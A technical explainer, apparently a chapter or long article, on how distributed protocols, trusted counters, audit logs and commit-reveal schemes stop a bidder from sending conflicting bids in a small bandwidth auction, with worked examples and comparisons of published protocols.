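Hu, Yao and Li (2026) explain in *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* that echoes alone prevent equivocation but may leave some honest processes without a value. In an asynchronous network, only some of the honest processes may receive the n − t echoes they need to accept one.

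Now suppose X sends 100 to G1 and Y, and 70 to G2 and Z. G1 and Y echo 100, and G2 and Z echo 70. X can add its own echo to each side, but that gives each value only three echoes, and four are needed. So no honest process declares itself ready. A ready message from X alone is not enough to change what the others do, so nobody ever accepts a bid from X.

X again fails to get a second unit, but this time the others cannot tell whether X is cheating or some messages are slow. The auction therefore needs a separate rule for a missing bid.

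X can do slightly better by sending 100 to G1, Y and Z, and 70 to G2. The bid of 100 then has three echoes, and X sends its own echo to G1 alone. G1 now has four echoes and declares itself ready. If X does nothing more, that is the only ready message, and nobody accepts. If X sends a ready message to Y, Y has two and declares itself ready. Everyone else now has two as well, from G1 and Y, so all four honest processes accept 100. X can therefore delay its last message until it has seen the other bids, and then decide whether its own will count. A bidder who has bid its true value under a strategyproof rule gains nothing from this, because withdrawing earns zero and bidding never earns less. But X can hold up the sale until somebody closes the phase.

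### Choosing between the protocols

A group with a common clock but no signatures can also use the phase-king protocol in *Lecture 10*. In this protocol, t + 1 participants take turns as king, starting with the sender. The king proposes a value, and the others compare their values in two rounds of messages. A participant that finds n − t matching messages in the second round keeps its value and ignores later kings. At least one king is honest, and everyone settles on a single value by the end of that king's turn.

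Suppose X sends 100 to G1 and Y, but 70 to G2 and Z. No value then gets four matches in X's turn. If G1 is the next king, it proposes 100 and everyone adopts that value. X then wins one unit at 60 and earns 40, as it would have by bidding honestly.

| | Dolev and Strong | Phase-king | Bracha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Synchronous | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
| Signatures | Yes | No | No |
| Dishonest processes tolerated | Any number | Fewer than n/3 | Fewer than n/3 |
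| Rounds | t + 1 | 3(t + 1) | 3 if the sender is honest |
| Messages | Order of n² | Order of n³ | Order of n² |
| If the sender is dishonest | All accept the same value or record "sender fault" | All accept the same value | All accept the same value, or nobody accepts any |
| What X earns in the example | 0 | 40 | 0 if the others go on without its bid |

A small auction needs a modest number of messages. With an honest sender and five processes, the signed protocol takes 4 messages in round 1 and 12 in round 2, leaving out copies sent back to the sender, for a total of 16 per bid and 48 for the bids of X, Y and Z. Bracha's protocol takes 4 messages to send the bid, 20 for echoes and 20 for ready messages, for a total of 44 per bid and 132 for all three. A single trusted registry needs 15 for all three bids. Dolev and Strong later reduced the number of messages in the signed protocol to the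 order of nt, still in t + 1 rounds, which helps in large groups.

In an auction, the number of dishonest participants a protocol can tolerate matters more than this overhead. Bracha's protocol tolerates one dishonest participant among five, but X has two rivals. If Y and Z both refuse to echo X's bid, the bid gets only three echoes and nobody accepts it. Without X the price falls to zero, so Y earns 80 instead of 20 and Z earns 60 instead of nothing. Y and Z cannot block the bid this way in the signed protocol, because X sends its signed bid directly to both gateways and nobody else can forge a second bid from X.

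Sheff, van Renesse and Myers (2014), in *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust*, distinguish these two kinds of harm. They show that in some protocols a liar cannot change a value but can make it unavailable. They also let each participant hold its own view of who might lie or crash, instead of assuming everyone agrees on a single number t.

Even a shared assumption need not treat all participants alike. Suppose everyone in the gateway auction expects that either at most two bidders or one gateway will cheat, but not both. They could then replace "four echoes" with "echoes from both gateways and one bidder, or from all three bidders and one gateway". Any two such groups still have an honest member in common, so two different bids cannot both get enough echoes. But X, G1 and G2 are now enough for X's bid, so Y and Z can no longer block it. *Monotone Erasure Codes* (2026) describes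 a reliable broadcast for general assumptions of this type, which uses the same send, echo and ready steps as Bracha's but needs less communication.

If the participants have a common clock and reliable keys, the signed protocol is the better choice for the gateways because it uses fewer resources, always ends, and does not depend on the rivals' cooperation. Bracha's protocol is for groups that cannot rely on messages arriving in time.

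### Channels that reach several peers at once

The limit of n > 3t assumes that every message has a single recipient. In *Byzantine Agreement Given Partial Broadcast*, Considine, Fitzi and colleagues (2005) examine what happens when participants also have channels that connect b of them at a time. When one member of such a group sends a message, all the others receive the same message. A radio frequency shared by three participants would be an example with b = 3.

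Considine and colleagues assume a synchronous network without signatures, in which every group of b participants has a channel of this kind. If h is the number of honest participants, they prove that broadcast to all n is possible if and only if

2n/h < b + 1.

Ordinary two-party channels have b = 2, which gives h > 2n/3, the classic limit. With b = 3 the condition becomes h > n/2, so any honest majority is enough. In terms of the number t of dishonest participants, the condition is t < n(b − 1)/(b + 1).

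| Participants each channel connects (b) | Dishonest share must be below | Most cheats among five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 2 |

Five participants can tolerate one cheat with two-party channels and two with three-party channels, but four-party channels bring no further gain. Three-party channels would also require ten groups, one for each way to choose three of the five participants. With n participants and b-party channels, the number of groups becomes enormous when n is large and b is middling.

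Considine and colleagues build their protocols from a weaker form of broadcast called proxcast. When the sender transmits a single bit, each recipient reaches one of k levels, from 0 to k − 1. If the sender is honest, everyone reaches the bottom level for a 0 and the top level for a 1. If the sender is dishonest, the honest recipients may disagree by at most one level. With three levels, for example, some may be at the top and others in the middle, but no two can be at opposite ends. With enough levels, proxcast can replace signatures in a protocol that would otherwise need them.

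A single channel shared by the gateways would be simpler. If X can reach G1 and G2 only over a channel that both hear, it cannot send them different bids, so the original attack fails. Over ordinary channels, trusted hardware that signs at most one bid per phase would also prevent the attack.

### Imitating a round without equivocation

Protocols are easier to design if dishonest processes cannot equivocate. Suppose gateways G1 and G2 have worked out different prices and ask X to cast the deciding vote. X can tell each gateway that it agrees with that gateway's price, so each sees a two-to-one majority for its own price. X could not do this if it had to send both gateways the same message.

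Losa and Gafni (2023), in *Consensus in the Unknown-Participation Message-Adversary Model*, show how to use two ordinary rounds to simulate one round without equivocation. Their method is meant for systems such as public blockchains, where participants come and go and nobody knows how many are online, so fixed thresholds such as n − t are useless. They assume a synchronous network, signed messages, and more honest than dishonest participants online in every round.

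1. In the first round, each process signs its message and sends it to everyone.
2. In the second round, each process forwards every signed message it has received to everyone. Each forwarded message is a claim about what the original sender said.
3. A process accepts a message from X if more than half of the processes it hears from in the second round claim that X sent it, and nobody claims that X sent anything else.
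4. If it has seen a claim about X but these conditions do not hold, it records a failure by X.

Suppose G1 accepts 100 from X. More than half of the processes that G1 heard from claimed that X bid 100, so at least one of them was honest and sent that claim to everyone. G2 has therefore seen the claim too and cannot accept 70. It either accepts 100 or records a failure.

In the gateway example, where X sends 100 to two of the others and 70 to the other two, everyone receives claims for both bids and records a failure. But suppose X sends 100 to G1 and Y and nothing to G2 and Z. In the second round, X tells only G1 that it bid 100. G1 now has this claim from three of the five processes, counting itself, and accepts the bid. G2 receives it only from G1 and Y, which is not a majority, and records a failure. G1 then sells a unit to X while G2 leaves X out of its ranking, and Y again gets nothing.

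This gives the same protection as consistent broadcast. Dolev and Strong note that two rounds are enough for crusader agreement, a slightly weaker goal than full agreement, in which some honest processes may accept a value while others find the sender faulty. To get everyone to the same result, Losa and Gafni run a further protocol on top of the imitated rounds. One version, which chooses a leader at random, takes 20 ordinary rounds on average. This is far slower than the two rounds of Dolev and Strong's protocol for t = 1, so the method makes sense only where participants cannot fix a list of names in advance.

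### Lower costs for long messages and large groups

In Bracha's protocol, every process sends a copy of the whole message to every other process, so broadcasting a message of |m| bits to n processes takes on the order of n²|m| bits of communication. Most attempts to reduce this use erasure codes, which cut a message into fragments so that a fraction of them is enough to rebuild it. Each process can then pass on a fragment instead of the whole message.

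Wang, Kullberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Bracha to Coded MBRB*, compared working implementations of Bracha's protocol and Coded MBRB, which uses erasure codes. With 30 processes and a 1 MB message, Bracha's protocol transmitted about 1.7 GB and the coded one about 128 MB. The coded protocol needed more computation, about 800 million processor instructions per process against 250 million, but it needed less than Bracha's for messages above roughly 6 MB. With five processes in a commercial cloud and an 8 MB message, Bracha's protocol took about 900 milliseconds and the coded one less than 400.

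A single price takes a few bytes, so none of this matters to the gateways. It could matter in an auction of many different items. A bidder who reports a separate value for every combination of 20 items has to send more than a million numbers, or about 8 MB at 8 bytes each.

Coded MBRB can also cope with lost messages, whereas Bracha's protocol assumes that every message between honest processes arrives. If the network may lose up to d copies of each message a process sends to the group, the requirement rises from n > 3t to n > 3t + 2d. With one cheat among them, five processes could not tolerate any losses, but six could tolerate one lost copy of each message. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only a certain number of the honest processes instead of all.

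Wang and colleagues also tested the software against faults, including a sender that gave different values to different parts of the network. In 92,190 runs across all their experiments, no two honest processes accepted different values. They describe the tests as evidence only about the cases they selected, since a real attacker could try many others.

Hu and colleagues don't use erasure codes. They reduce the average communication per message over a long series of messages from the same sender. Each message goes to a small random committee, and more than half of its members must sign the message before the sender may send the next one. Each new committee also confirms the sender's earlier messages. After enough committees, more than t honest processes have almost certainly confirmed a given message, and a conflicting one can no longer succeed. On average, each message requires on the order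 of n|m| + n²k bits of communication, where k is the length of a signature or hash.

This method reduces communication only if messages are long compared with signatures. With five processes, a 32-bit bid and k = 256, and ignoring constant factors, the n²k term alone is 6,400 bits, while n²|m| for Bracha's protocol is 800 bits. The method also assumes that messages arrive in a random order that no adversary can choose. Hu and colleagues prove that in a fully asynchronous network, small committees cannot replace the larger vote if up to a third of the processes may be dishonest.

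The minimum of t + 1 rounds applies only to deterministic protocols. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) presents a randomised protocol that takes about t²/n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. It solves the related problem in which every process starts with its own value, and it requires t < n/3. With 10,000 processes, of which 1,000 may be dishonest, t²/n is 100, while a deterministic protocol needs at least 1,001 rounds. *Sublinear-Round Broadcast without Trusted Setup* (Alexandru, Loss and colleagues, 2024) also gets below t + 1 rounds, even when most participants are dishonest. Its protocol needs signatures, but participants can generate their own keys and post them on a public bulletin board. Neither result helps the gateways, because the deterministic minimum for t = 1 is only two rounds.

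A large auction with few suspected cheats can reduce communication further by having fewer participants run the protocol. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026) describes a simple way to do this when fewer than half of the participants are dishonest. A committee runs the protocol, and its size is proportional to t, the maximum number of dishonest participants. Each member then sends the result to everyone outside the committee, and they accept the result that most members sent. If an auction has 1,000 bidders and at most 10 may be dishonest, a committee of 21 is enough for the signed protocol, because at least 11 of its members are honest.

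## Preventing or proving a second message with counters, logs and signatures

The broadcast protocols allow X to send two bids and rely on the other processes to compare what they received. Two other approaches reduce this work. One uses a trusted device, attached to each bidder's computer, that won't certify a second bid. The other runs the auction without any comparison, and the participants can look for proof of a second bid afterwards.

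Checking for conflicting messages afterwards is enough if the participants can still reverse the outcome or make the sender pay. Suppose the gateways sell bandwidth for tomorrow and discover tonight that X bid 100 at G1 and 70 at G2. They can cancel the sales and start again. If they discover it two days later, X has already used both units, but its deposit can still cover the 20 that Y lost. After that payment, X is left with 30, less than the 40 it would have earned by bidding honestly.

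Detecting the second bid later is not enough if X has no deposit and bid under a name it can abandon, or if X wanted to hurt Y and accepts the penalty. In those cases the second bid has to fail before anyone acts on it.

### A log that its owner cannot rewrite

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposes a small trusted module, A2M, that sits beside each untrusted program and keeps numbered logs for it. The program can append a value, look one up, skip ahead or delete the oldest entries, but it cannot replace a value. When the program looks up a slot, the module returns an attestation, a signed statement of what the slot contains.

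In the gateway auction, this could work as follows.

1. Next to X's name, the registry lists the public key of X's module and the log that X will use.
2. The rules reserve slot 2 of that log for the bidding phase.
3. X's process puts a hash of its bid, 100, in slot 2 and sends everyone the bid with the module's attestation.
4. Each recipient checks the signature, the slot number and the hash.

X can still append 70, but the value goes into slot 3, and G2 does not accept a bid from slot 3. The gateways can reject the second bid without exchanging messages.

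Each slot also stores a running hash of everything up to that point. If x is the value in slot H, the running hash is

d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_{H−1}),

where h is the hash function and ‖ joins strings together. Two people who find that their latest running hashes match therefore know that their whole histories match, unless the program has used the skip operation, which restarts the chain.

Chun and colleagues tested a software version of the module with a file service that runs on several servers. They report that the service was about 4% slower than under a standard Byzantine protocol, but could tolerate just under half of the servers being dishonest instead of just under a third.

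### A counter in place of the log

A log takes up protected memory, which is expensive. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) shows that a counter and a secret key are enough. Its device, a "trinket", could be as simple as something that plugs into a USB port. To certify a message, the owner gives the trinket a hash of the message and a new counter value, which must not be lower than the current one. The trinket signs the hash together with its own identity, the counter's identity, the old value and the new value, then sets the counter to the new value.

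If registration is phase 1 and bidding is phase 2, X's counter is 1 when bidding opens. X now tries to send two bids.

| X's message | Old value | New value | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, to G1 | 1 | 2 | Accepts it as X's bid |
| 70, to G2 | 2 | 3 | Rejects it, because the message for value 2 is missing |

The second message shows G2 that X certified something else first, because G2 has seen X's counter at 1 and now sees it go from 2 to 3. X cannot close the gap, because an attestation with old value c and new value c′ uses up every value above c through c′, and no two attestations overlap. The trinket will also sign a message without moving the counter, so that owners can prove its current value. Recipients must therefore reject any bid whose old and new values are equal.

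Levin and colleagues also show that the device is nearly as simple as possible, because a module that has to certify n messages needs at least log₂ n bits of memory, or two bits for four phases. With less memory, it would be in the same state before two of the messages, so its state could not show that it had already certified the earlier one.

Recipients can use the counter in two ways, which *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) calls detecting and preventing equivocation. To detect it, recipients accept messages only in an unbroken numbered series. Suppose a sender certifies two conflicting statements with the values 47 and 55. A recipient who never gets number 47 accepts nothing after 46. One who gets 47 but not 55 accepts nothing after 54, and one who gets both has proof of the conflict. Two honest recipients therefore never accept different statements.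 To prevent equivocation, the rules assign a number in advance to each occasion, such as "X's bid in auction 12", and the module certifies at most one message for each. A recipient can then accept a message without having seen the earlier ones. This makes the module slightly more complicated, but it suits an auction, which has few phases, all known beforehand.

Both methods fail if X can choose the counter. X could create two counters, certify 100 with value 2 of one and 70 with value 2 of the other, and show each gateway a different counter. The participants have to know beforehand which counter X will use, so the registry should list it. The registry must also ensure that nobody registers twice with two trinkets.

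A counter also does not make a message true or complete. Levin and colleagues give an example from BitTorrent, a network where peers trade pieces of a file. Suppose each peer certifies how many pieces it has and who sent them. Mallory gets a piece from Alice and certifies a list with that one piece. She then gets pieces from Bob and Charlie and certifies a list of two that leaves out Alice's. She has certified only one list for each number but has still hidden Alice's piece. Levin and colleagues fix this by having each attestation also name the latest piece, so Bob and Charlie cannot both accept the same list.

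### Why a counter needs signatures that others can check

A counter does not stop X from sending a bid of 100 to G1 and nothing to G2. Madsen's doctoral thesis shows how trusted hardware can turn Byzantine faults into omissions like this one. Y still loses its unit if G2 goes ahead without X's bid.

G1 could forward X's bid to G2, but this helps only if G2 can check for itself that the bid came from X. Authentication that allows this is called transferable. Digital signatures are transferable, but a code computed with a key that only X and G1 share is not, because G1 could have computed the code itself.

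Clement, Junqueira and colleagues prove in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that reliable broadcast in an asynchronous network with n ≤ 3t requires both non-equivocation and transferable authentication. With both, n = 2t + 1 is enough.

The proofs work by making one process wait for another that may have crashed. Take X, G1 and G2, with t = 1.

- *Counters without signatures*: X bids 100. G1 is dishonest and behaves towards everyone as if X had bid 70, so it does not equivocate. X's own messages to G2 are slow. G2 cannot wait for them, because X might have bid 70 and then crashed after G1 accepted it, and in that case G2 would have to accept 70 too. So G2 accepts 70, while X has recorded 100.
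- *Signatures without counters*: X signs 100 for G1 and 70 for G2, and messages between the gateways are slow. Neither gateway can wait for the other, which might have crashed, so each accepts the bid it has. When the two signed bids finally come together, they prove that X cheated, but both gateways have already accepted them.

With counters and signatures together, G1 cannot invent a bid from X, and X cannot certify two bids. Clement and colleagues give a general method for converting a protocol that tolerates t crashes into one that tolerates t Byzantine processes. The converted protocol needs no more processes or messages than the original, but its messages are much longer. Each recipient checks that a message could have resulted from following the protocol. A bid is an input from outside the protocol, and any such input passes this check, so the payment rule still has to deter false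 bids.

For five processes, the limit rises from one dishonest process to two. Y and Z could block X's bid in Bracha's protocol by refusing to echo it, but with counters and signatures, X, G1 and G2 can complete the broadcast without them. If messages arrive within a known time, however, the participants do not need counters, because Dolev and Strong's protocol tolerates any number of dishonest processes using signatures alone.

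### The dispute over trusted components

Most work on trusted counters concerns replicated services, in which a group of servers carries out clients' requests in the same order. Counters reduce the number of servers needed from 3t + 1 to 2t + 1. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) argues that three drawbacks outweigh this reduction.

The first reason is that clients may wait too long for an answer. With 2t + 1 servers, t + 1 are enough to settle a request, but t of those may be dishonest. If messages to the other honest servers are delayed, only one honest server answers, and the client needs t + 1 matching answers. Bessani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that some protocols with 3t + 1 servers share it. Servers can solve it by forwarding proof of each decision. Bessani and colleagues calculate that, with 500 requests in each batch, this adds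 2% to the number of messages for t = 10 and 5% for t = 30. The amount of data can grow by much more, up to 89% for t = 30 and short requests.

Gupta and colleagues also object that counters slow the service down. Because a counter only goes up, a server that has certified request 8 cannot then certify request 7, so it cannot handle requests out of order. Their own protocols use 3t + 1 servers, of which only the leader needs a counter, and they measured up to 185% more throughput than with existing counter-based protocols. Bessani and colleagues reply that servers can overlap the phases of successive requests or use several counters in parallel. They add that a leader needs about 50% more bandwidth with 3t + 1 servers, and that the published description of Gupta and colleagues' protocols does not rule out the trick with two counters.

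These two objections hardly affect an auction with five participants, since each process sends only a few messages. The third objection, that the owner of a counter may be able to turn it back, is far more serious.

### Turning back the counter

Suppose X saves the state of its module while the counter is at 1. It certifies the bid of 100, then restores the saved state and certifies the bid of 70. Both attestations run from 1 to 2, both signatures are valid, and X again gets two units. Gupta and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which honest servers carry out different requests at the same place in the order.

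The danger applies to SGX, a protected area in some Intel processors that is often used for such modules. SGX can store its state on disk in encrypted form but cannot check whether the copy it reads back is the latest. Bessani and colleagues answer that a module need not store anything on disk. If it keeps its counter and key only in protected memory, a restart destroys both, and the other participants treat it as crashed. Equivocation remains impossible, but an honest bidder whose computer restarts during the auction can no longer bid.

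Some counters survive a restart safely, but Gupta and colleagues consider them impractical because each use takes tens of milliseconds and the hardware allows only a limited number of writes. These limits are a problem for a service that handles thousands of requests per second. A bidder in the gateway auction would use the counter about four times, taking well under a second in total, so the slow, safe counter is the right choice there.

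The module also has to resist its own owner, because every bidder in an auction has a motive to attack its own module. Chun and colleagues compare five ways to build one and conclude that only separate hardware and a remote service run by a trusted provider work against a malicious owner. The other three isolate the module in software, which protects an honest owner against hackers. A remote service that certifies one message per bidder is close to a trusted registry, so hardware is the real alternative to a registry, and everyone must then trust the hardware's manufacturer.

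If the power fails after Z's trinket has advanced its counter but before Z's computer has saved the attestation, Z cannot produce the message for that counter value and appears to be hiding something, even if Z is honest. The trinket therefore keeps its last few attestations in memory so that Z can retrieve them after the restart.

### Two signatures that convict the sender

Without special hardware, participants can still prove equivocation if senders sign each bid together with the auction number and the phase. Suppose G1 holds "auction 12, bidding, 100" and G2 holds "auction 12, bidding, 70", both signed by X. Anyone who has both messages can show them to an arbitrator, who only has to check the signatures against X's public key and needs to know nothing else about the auction. It doesn't matter whether the accuser is honest, because nobody without X's secret key could have made either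 signature.

The auction number and phase in each signed message protect X from a false accusation. Without them, Y could present today's bid of 100 and a bid of 70 that X signed last week as proof that X sent two bids in the same auction. X's own software could also produce such proof by accident if it crashes after sending a bid and signs a different one when it restarts. X should therefore save each signed message before sending it.

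*Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* (Zamfir, Calancea et al., 2022) defines two kinds of evidence against a process X. Another process has local evidence if it has seen two messages from X that X could not have sent in a single run of the protocol. Global evidence is a message from X that some process has seen but X's own state does not record as sent. Only an observer who could see the state of every process at once would notice it.

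Before the gateways compare bids, there may be global evidence against X, but neither gateway has local evidence. Once G1 has seen both bids, it has local evidence that nothing later can remove. Global evidence can disappear, because X may still send the message in the normal way and record it. Zamfir and colleagues prove that local evidence implies global evidence, but not the reverse. Penalties should therefore depend only on local evidence, because participants can obtain it and it lasts.

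Two conflicting messages can prove equivocation even if they are not both bids. In one of the protocols that Zamfir and colleagues analyse, every message includes the sender's full history. Suppose X sends G1 a bid as its first message, then sends G2 a message whose history includes receiving Y's bid but not sending one of its own. The two histories conflict, so G1 and G2 can together prove that X equivocated.

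Silence leaves no such evidence. If G2 complains that X never sent a bid, X can reply that it did and that the network or G2 lost it. An arbitrator has nothing to check, because a missing message carries no signature. Signed receipts don't solve this, since G2 can receive the bid and refuse to sign for it. The arbitrator can, however, ask X for the bid and pass it on to G2. An honest X clears itself by answering. If X stays silent, the others may decide to go on without it, but they cannot prove that it cheated.

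### Witnesses who check the whole record

Two conflicting messages can prove X's guilt only if somebody brings them together. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does this routinely. It guarantees that if a fault affects an honest process, the participants will eventually detect it and have proof of who was responsible. An honest process can always refute a false accusation. Levin and colleagues explain the system as follows.

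1. Each process keeps a numbered log of all the messages it sends and receives, with a running hash like the one in A2M.
2. With every message, it sends a signed statement, called an authenticator, that gives the number of the log entry and the running hash at that point.
3. The recipient passes the authenticator on to the sender's witnesses, a group of other processes whose job is to check the sender.
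4. The witnesses obtain the sender's log, compare it with the authenticators, and run a correct copy of the sender's program to see whether it would have sent the same messages.

Suppose X sends its usual two bids. If X logs both, the witnesses see that the correct program would have sent everyone the same bid. If X leaves out the bid of 70, its log does not match the authenticator that G2 received. If X keeps a separate log for each gateway, the witnesses end up with two different running hashes for the same entry, both signed by X.

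The witnesses can catch a false computation in the same way. If X reports that Y and Z would have only 80 between them without X, the witnesses can run the correct program and get 140. The program must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The witnesses still cannot detect a false bid, because X's value is an input that only X knows.

PeerReview does not prevent any of this. The gateways may have handed over both units long before the witnesses finish, so the system suits cases where the participants can still reverse the outcome or fine the cheat.

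The main drawback is the extra communication. With W witnesses per process, each ordinary message leads to on the order of W² extra ones, because the witnesses also have to compare what they have received. With four witnesses, that means about 16 extra messages, ignoring constant factors. Levin and colleagues show that a trinket reduces this overhead to a constant. If X's trinket certifies every log entry, X cannot keep two logs, so the witnesses no longer have to consult each other. Each witness just asks X for the entries since its last check.

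At least one of X's witnesses must be honest, or nobody will report what the log shows. Y, G1 and G2 would be good choices because they have the most to lose if X cheats. They may be biased against X, but they cannot forge its authenticators.

### One public log with two histories

Instead of checking one another's records, participants could post all their bids on a public log, but the server that keeps the log can then equivocate. Chun and colleagues call this a forking attack. Suppose client a adds an entry, client b adds one, and client a adds another. When client b next reads the log, the server omits the last entry. Client b then adds its own entry to the shortened log, and from then on the two clients see different histories. Each history is consistent and contains all of that client's own entries, so neither client can detect the attack alone.

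The result is called a split view. Hiding X's bid from G2 alone would do the same damage as leaving X off G2's copy of the registry's list.

The keeper can publish a short digest of the log to make comparison easy. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, by Maniatis and Baker, describes a log whose digest commits the keeper to the contents and order of the entries. If the keeper signs each digest along with the number of entries it covers, two different signed digests for the same number prove that the keeper equivocated. As with the registry's lists, G1 and G2 have to compare digests over a channel that the keeper does not control.

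Readers who compare digests after the sale will discover a split view too late to stop it, but co-signing witnesses can prevent one. Each witness signs a digest only if it extends the last one that witness signed, and readers ignore any digest with fewer than k signatures from the w witnesses. To show two conflicting histories, the keeper needs k signatures for each, so at least 2k − w witnesses must sign both. If readers require two signatures from three witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. If they require all three, every witness would have to be dishonest, but any one of them could stop the log by refusing to sign.

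Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal can pose as the bank. The authorities therefore submit certificates to the logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single root hash covers everything. Proving that a certificate is among a million entries takes about 20 hashes, and a similar proof shows that a newer root extends an older one.

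Chrome and Safari have required such promises since 2018, and Firefox began to require them on desktop computers in February 2025. A log that colluded with the criminal could still show the bank a version without the false certificate. The main defence in 2025 was that browsers required promises from at least two logs, so one dishonest log was not enough to hide a false certificate. Browsers did not require signatures from witnesses. Logs were moving to a simpler format, which stores the tree as ordinary files and publishes its root in a form that witnesses can co-sign. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would close its older logs in February 2026 and keep those in the new format.

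Late detection is more tolerable for certificates than for auctions. An authority can revoke a false certificate, and browsers can stop accepting a log whose operator has cheated. The gateways cannot take back bandwidth that X has used, so they should agree on the list of bids before they sell. The simplest way is for the gateways to act as witnesses themselves. If each sells only from a list whose digest both have signed, a split view halts the sale instead of giving X two units.

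## Closing a phase: deadlines, sealed bids and refusals to reveal

Even if every participant sends everyone the same single message, whoever sends last has an advantage. For example, if G1 has registered a false bidder, it can wait for the other bids and then enter a single bid of 79 to raise the price. Termination detection does not prevent this, because it shows only that everyone has finished.

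Under the gateway rule, a real bidder with a fixed value gains nothing by waiting. Waiting helps when winners pay their own bids or when values change. *Leaderless Auctions* (2024), from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, gives an example with both. Alice bids $10,000 for one unit of the currency ether. A few seconds later the market price jumps to $11,000, and Bob, who can bid after her, bids $10,001 and makes $999. If the price had fallen, Bob would have stayed out and left Alice to overpay. Alice therefore wins only when she makes no profit, so she stops bidding and the seller earns less.

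Traders call Bob's privilege a last look. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) finds that when values come from a regular distribution, a seller who can commit to a format does at least as well with a sealed first-price auction as by granting anyone a last look. However, according to Paradigm's *Timing Advantages in Onchain Auctions* (2025), a participant whose only advantage is timing takes some of the value, but the auction can stay competitive enough to leave some for the seller.

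### Commit, then reveal

The usual remedy is to make everyone choose a bid before anyone can read one.

1. *Commit*: each bidder picks a random string r, computes a commitment to its bid b and broadcasts the commitment.
2. *Close*: at the deadline, the participants fix the list of commitments.
3. *Reveal*: each bidder broadcasts b and r, and the others check them against the commitment.
4. *Compute*: the participants apply the auction rule to the opened bids.

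Cryptographers call a commitment hiding if nobody can work out the bid from it, and binding if its owner cannot change the bid. A plain hash of the bid is binding but not hiding, because anyone can hash every whole number up to 120 and look for a match. Hashing the bid together with a long random string makes that search infeasible.

Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptobazaar*, describe another standard method, the Pedersen commitment:

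C = bG + rH.

Here G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, and H = hG for some number h that nobody knows. The commitment therefore equals (b + hr)G. In a toy version with h = 7 and arithmetic modulo 101, a bid of 60 with r = 5 gives 60 + 35 = 95, and a bid of 81 with r = 2 gives 81 + 14 = 95. Every possible bid fits the commitment with some r, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which one the bidder chose. To switch bids, the bidder would need a second pair, b′ and r′, that fits the same commitment. A bidder with both pairs could calculate h = (b − b′)/(r′ − r), which in the toy version is −21/−3 = 7. In a large, well-chosen group, no known method finds h in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

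The commitment should also include the bidder's name and the auction number. Otherwise Y could send a copy of X's commitment as its own, wait for X to open it and then copy the opening.

X can no longer show G1 a bid of 100 and G2 a bid of 70, because a commitment can be opened to only one bid. But X can still open its bid to G1 alone, at the last moment, so that G1 has no time to pass it on. The reveal phase, like the commit phase, therefore needs a broadcast protocol that ends with everyone in agreement, such as Dolev and Strong's.

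### The option to stay silent

A commitment fixes what X can reveal but does not force X to reveal it. If X waits until the others have opened their bids, it can decide whether its own should count. Suppose X commits to 100 because a customer has ordered the bandwidth, and the customer then cancels. If X opened its bid, it would pay 60 for a unit it no longer needs, so it stays silent. Y and Z get the two units for nothing, and the gateways lose 120 between them.

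X can also commit to several bids and open only those that turn out well. Suppose X registers a second name, commits to 100 under one name and 70 under the other, and values a second unit at 70. Z bids 60 as usual, and Y is equally likely to bid 62 or 80.

| X's strategy | X earns if Y bids 62 | X earns if Y bids 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bid of 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two bids, opens both | 46 | 30 | 38 |
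| Two bids, opens the second only if it pays | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| The same, but loses a deposit of 6 for an unopened bid | 46 | 34 | 40 |

If X must open both bids, using a second name loses it money on average. If X can leave a bid unopened, it gains 3, and a deposit of 6 removes that gain. With a deposit above 10, X prefers to open the second bid even when Y bids 80, which leaves it worse off than with a single bid. A deposit does not help if Y is very likely to bid 62, because X then profits from the second name even when it opens both bids.

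*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much such an option would matter on Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Under a planned upgrade, firms called builders will bid for the right to fill each block. The winner commits to the contents at the start, but for about 8 seconds afterwards it can withhold some of the data and leave the block empty. It pays its bid either way, but withholding lets it escape any loss on trades it put in the block.

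Across nearly 1.9 million past blocks, withholding would have been profitable in an estimated 0.82% of blocks on average, and in up to 6% on days when prices moved sharply. The option to withhold also changes behaviour beforehand. In one example, a builder that would otherwise make no risky trade makes a large one, because it can keep a gain and cancel a loss. A shorter window or a penalty for withholding reduces the problem. By late November 2026, developers had scheduled the upgrade for a test network but not for Ethereum's main one, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

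*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) concludes that commit-then-reveal needs either a penalty that makes opening worthwhile or a way to force bids open. In Ferreira and Weinberg's commitment auction, bidders pay a fine for unopened bids. Designers force bids open with timed commitments, which anyone can open after a long enough computation. Huang, Su and colleagues, in *Optimizing Liveness for Blockchain-Based Sealed-Bid Auctions in Rational Settings*, combine these with a deposit that entitles its owner to exactly one anonymous bid. X's second bid of 70 would then count even if X did not want it to.

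Forced opening can be expensive. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) reports that in Riggs, an earlier system of this kind, each bid costs about 2.5 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. A simple payment has traditionally cost 21,000 gas. Forced opening also cannot make a winner pay, so the auction still needs deposits.

### A late message or none at all

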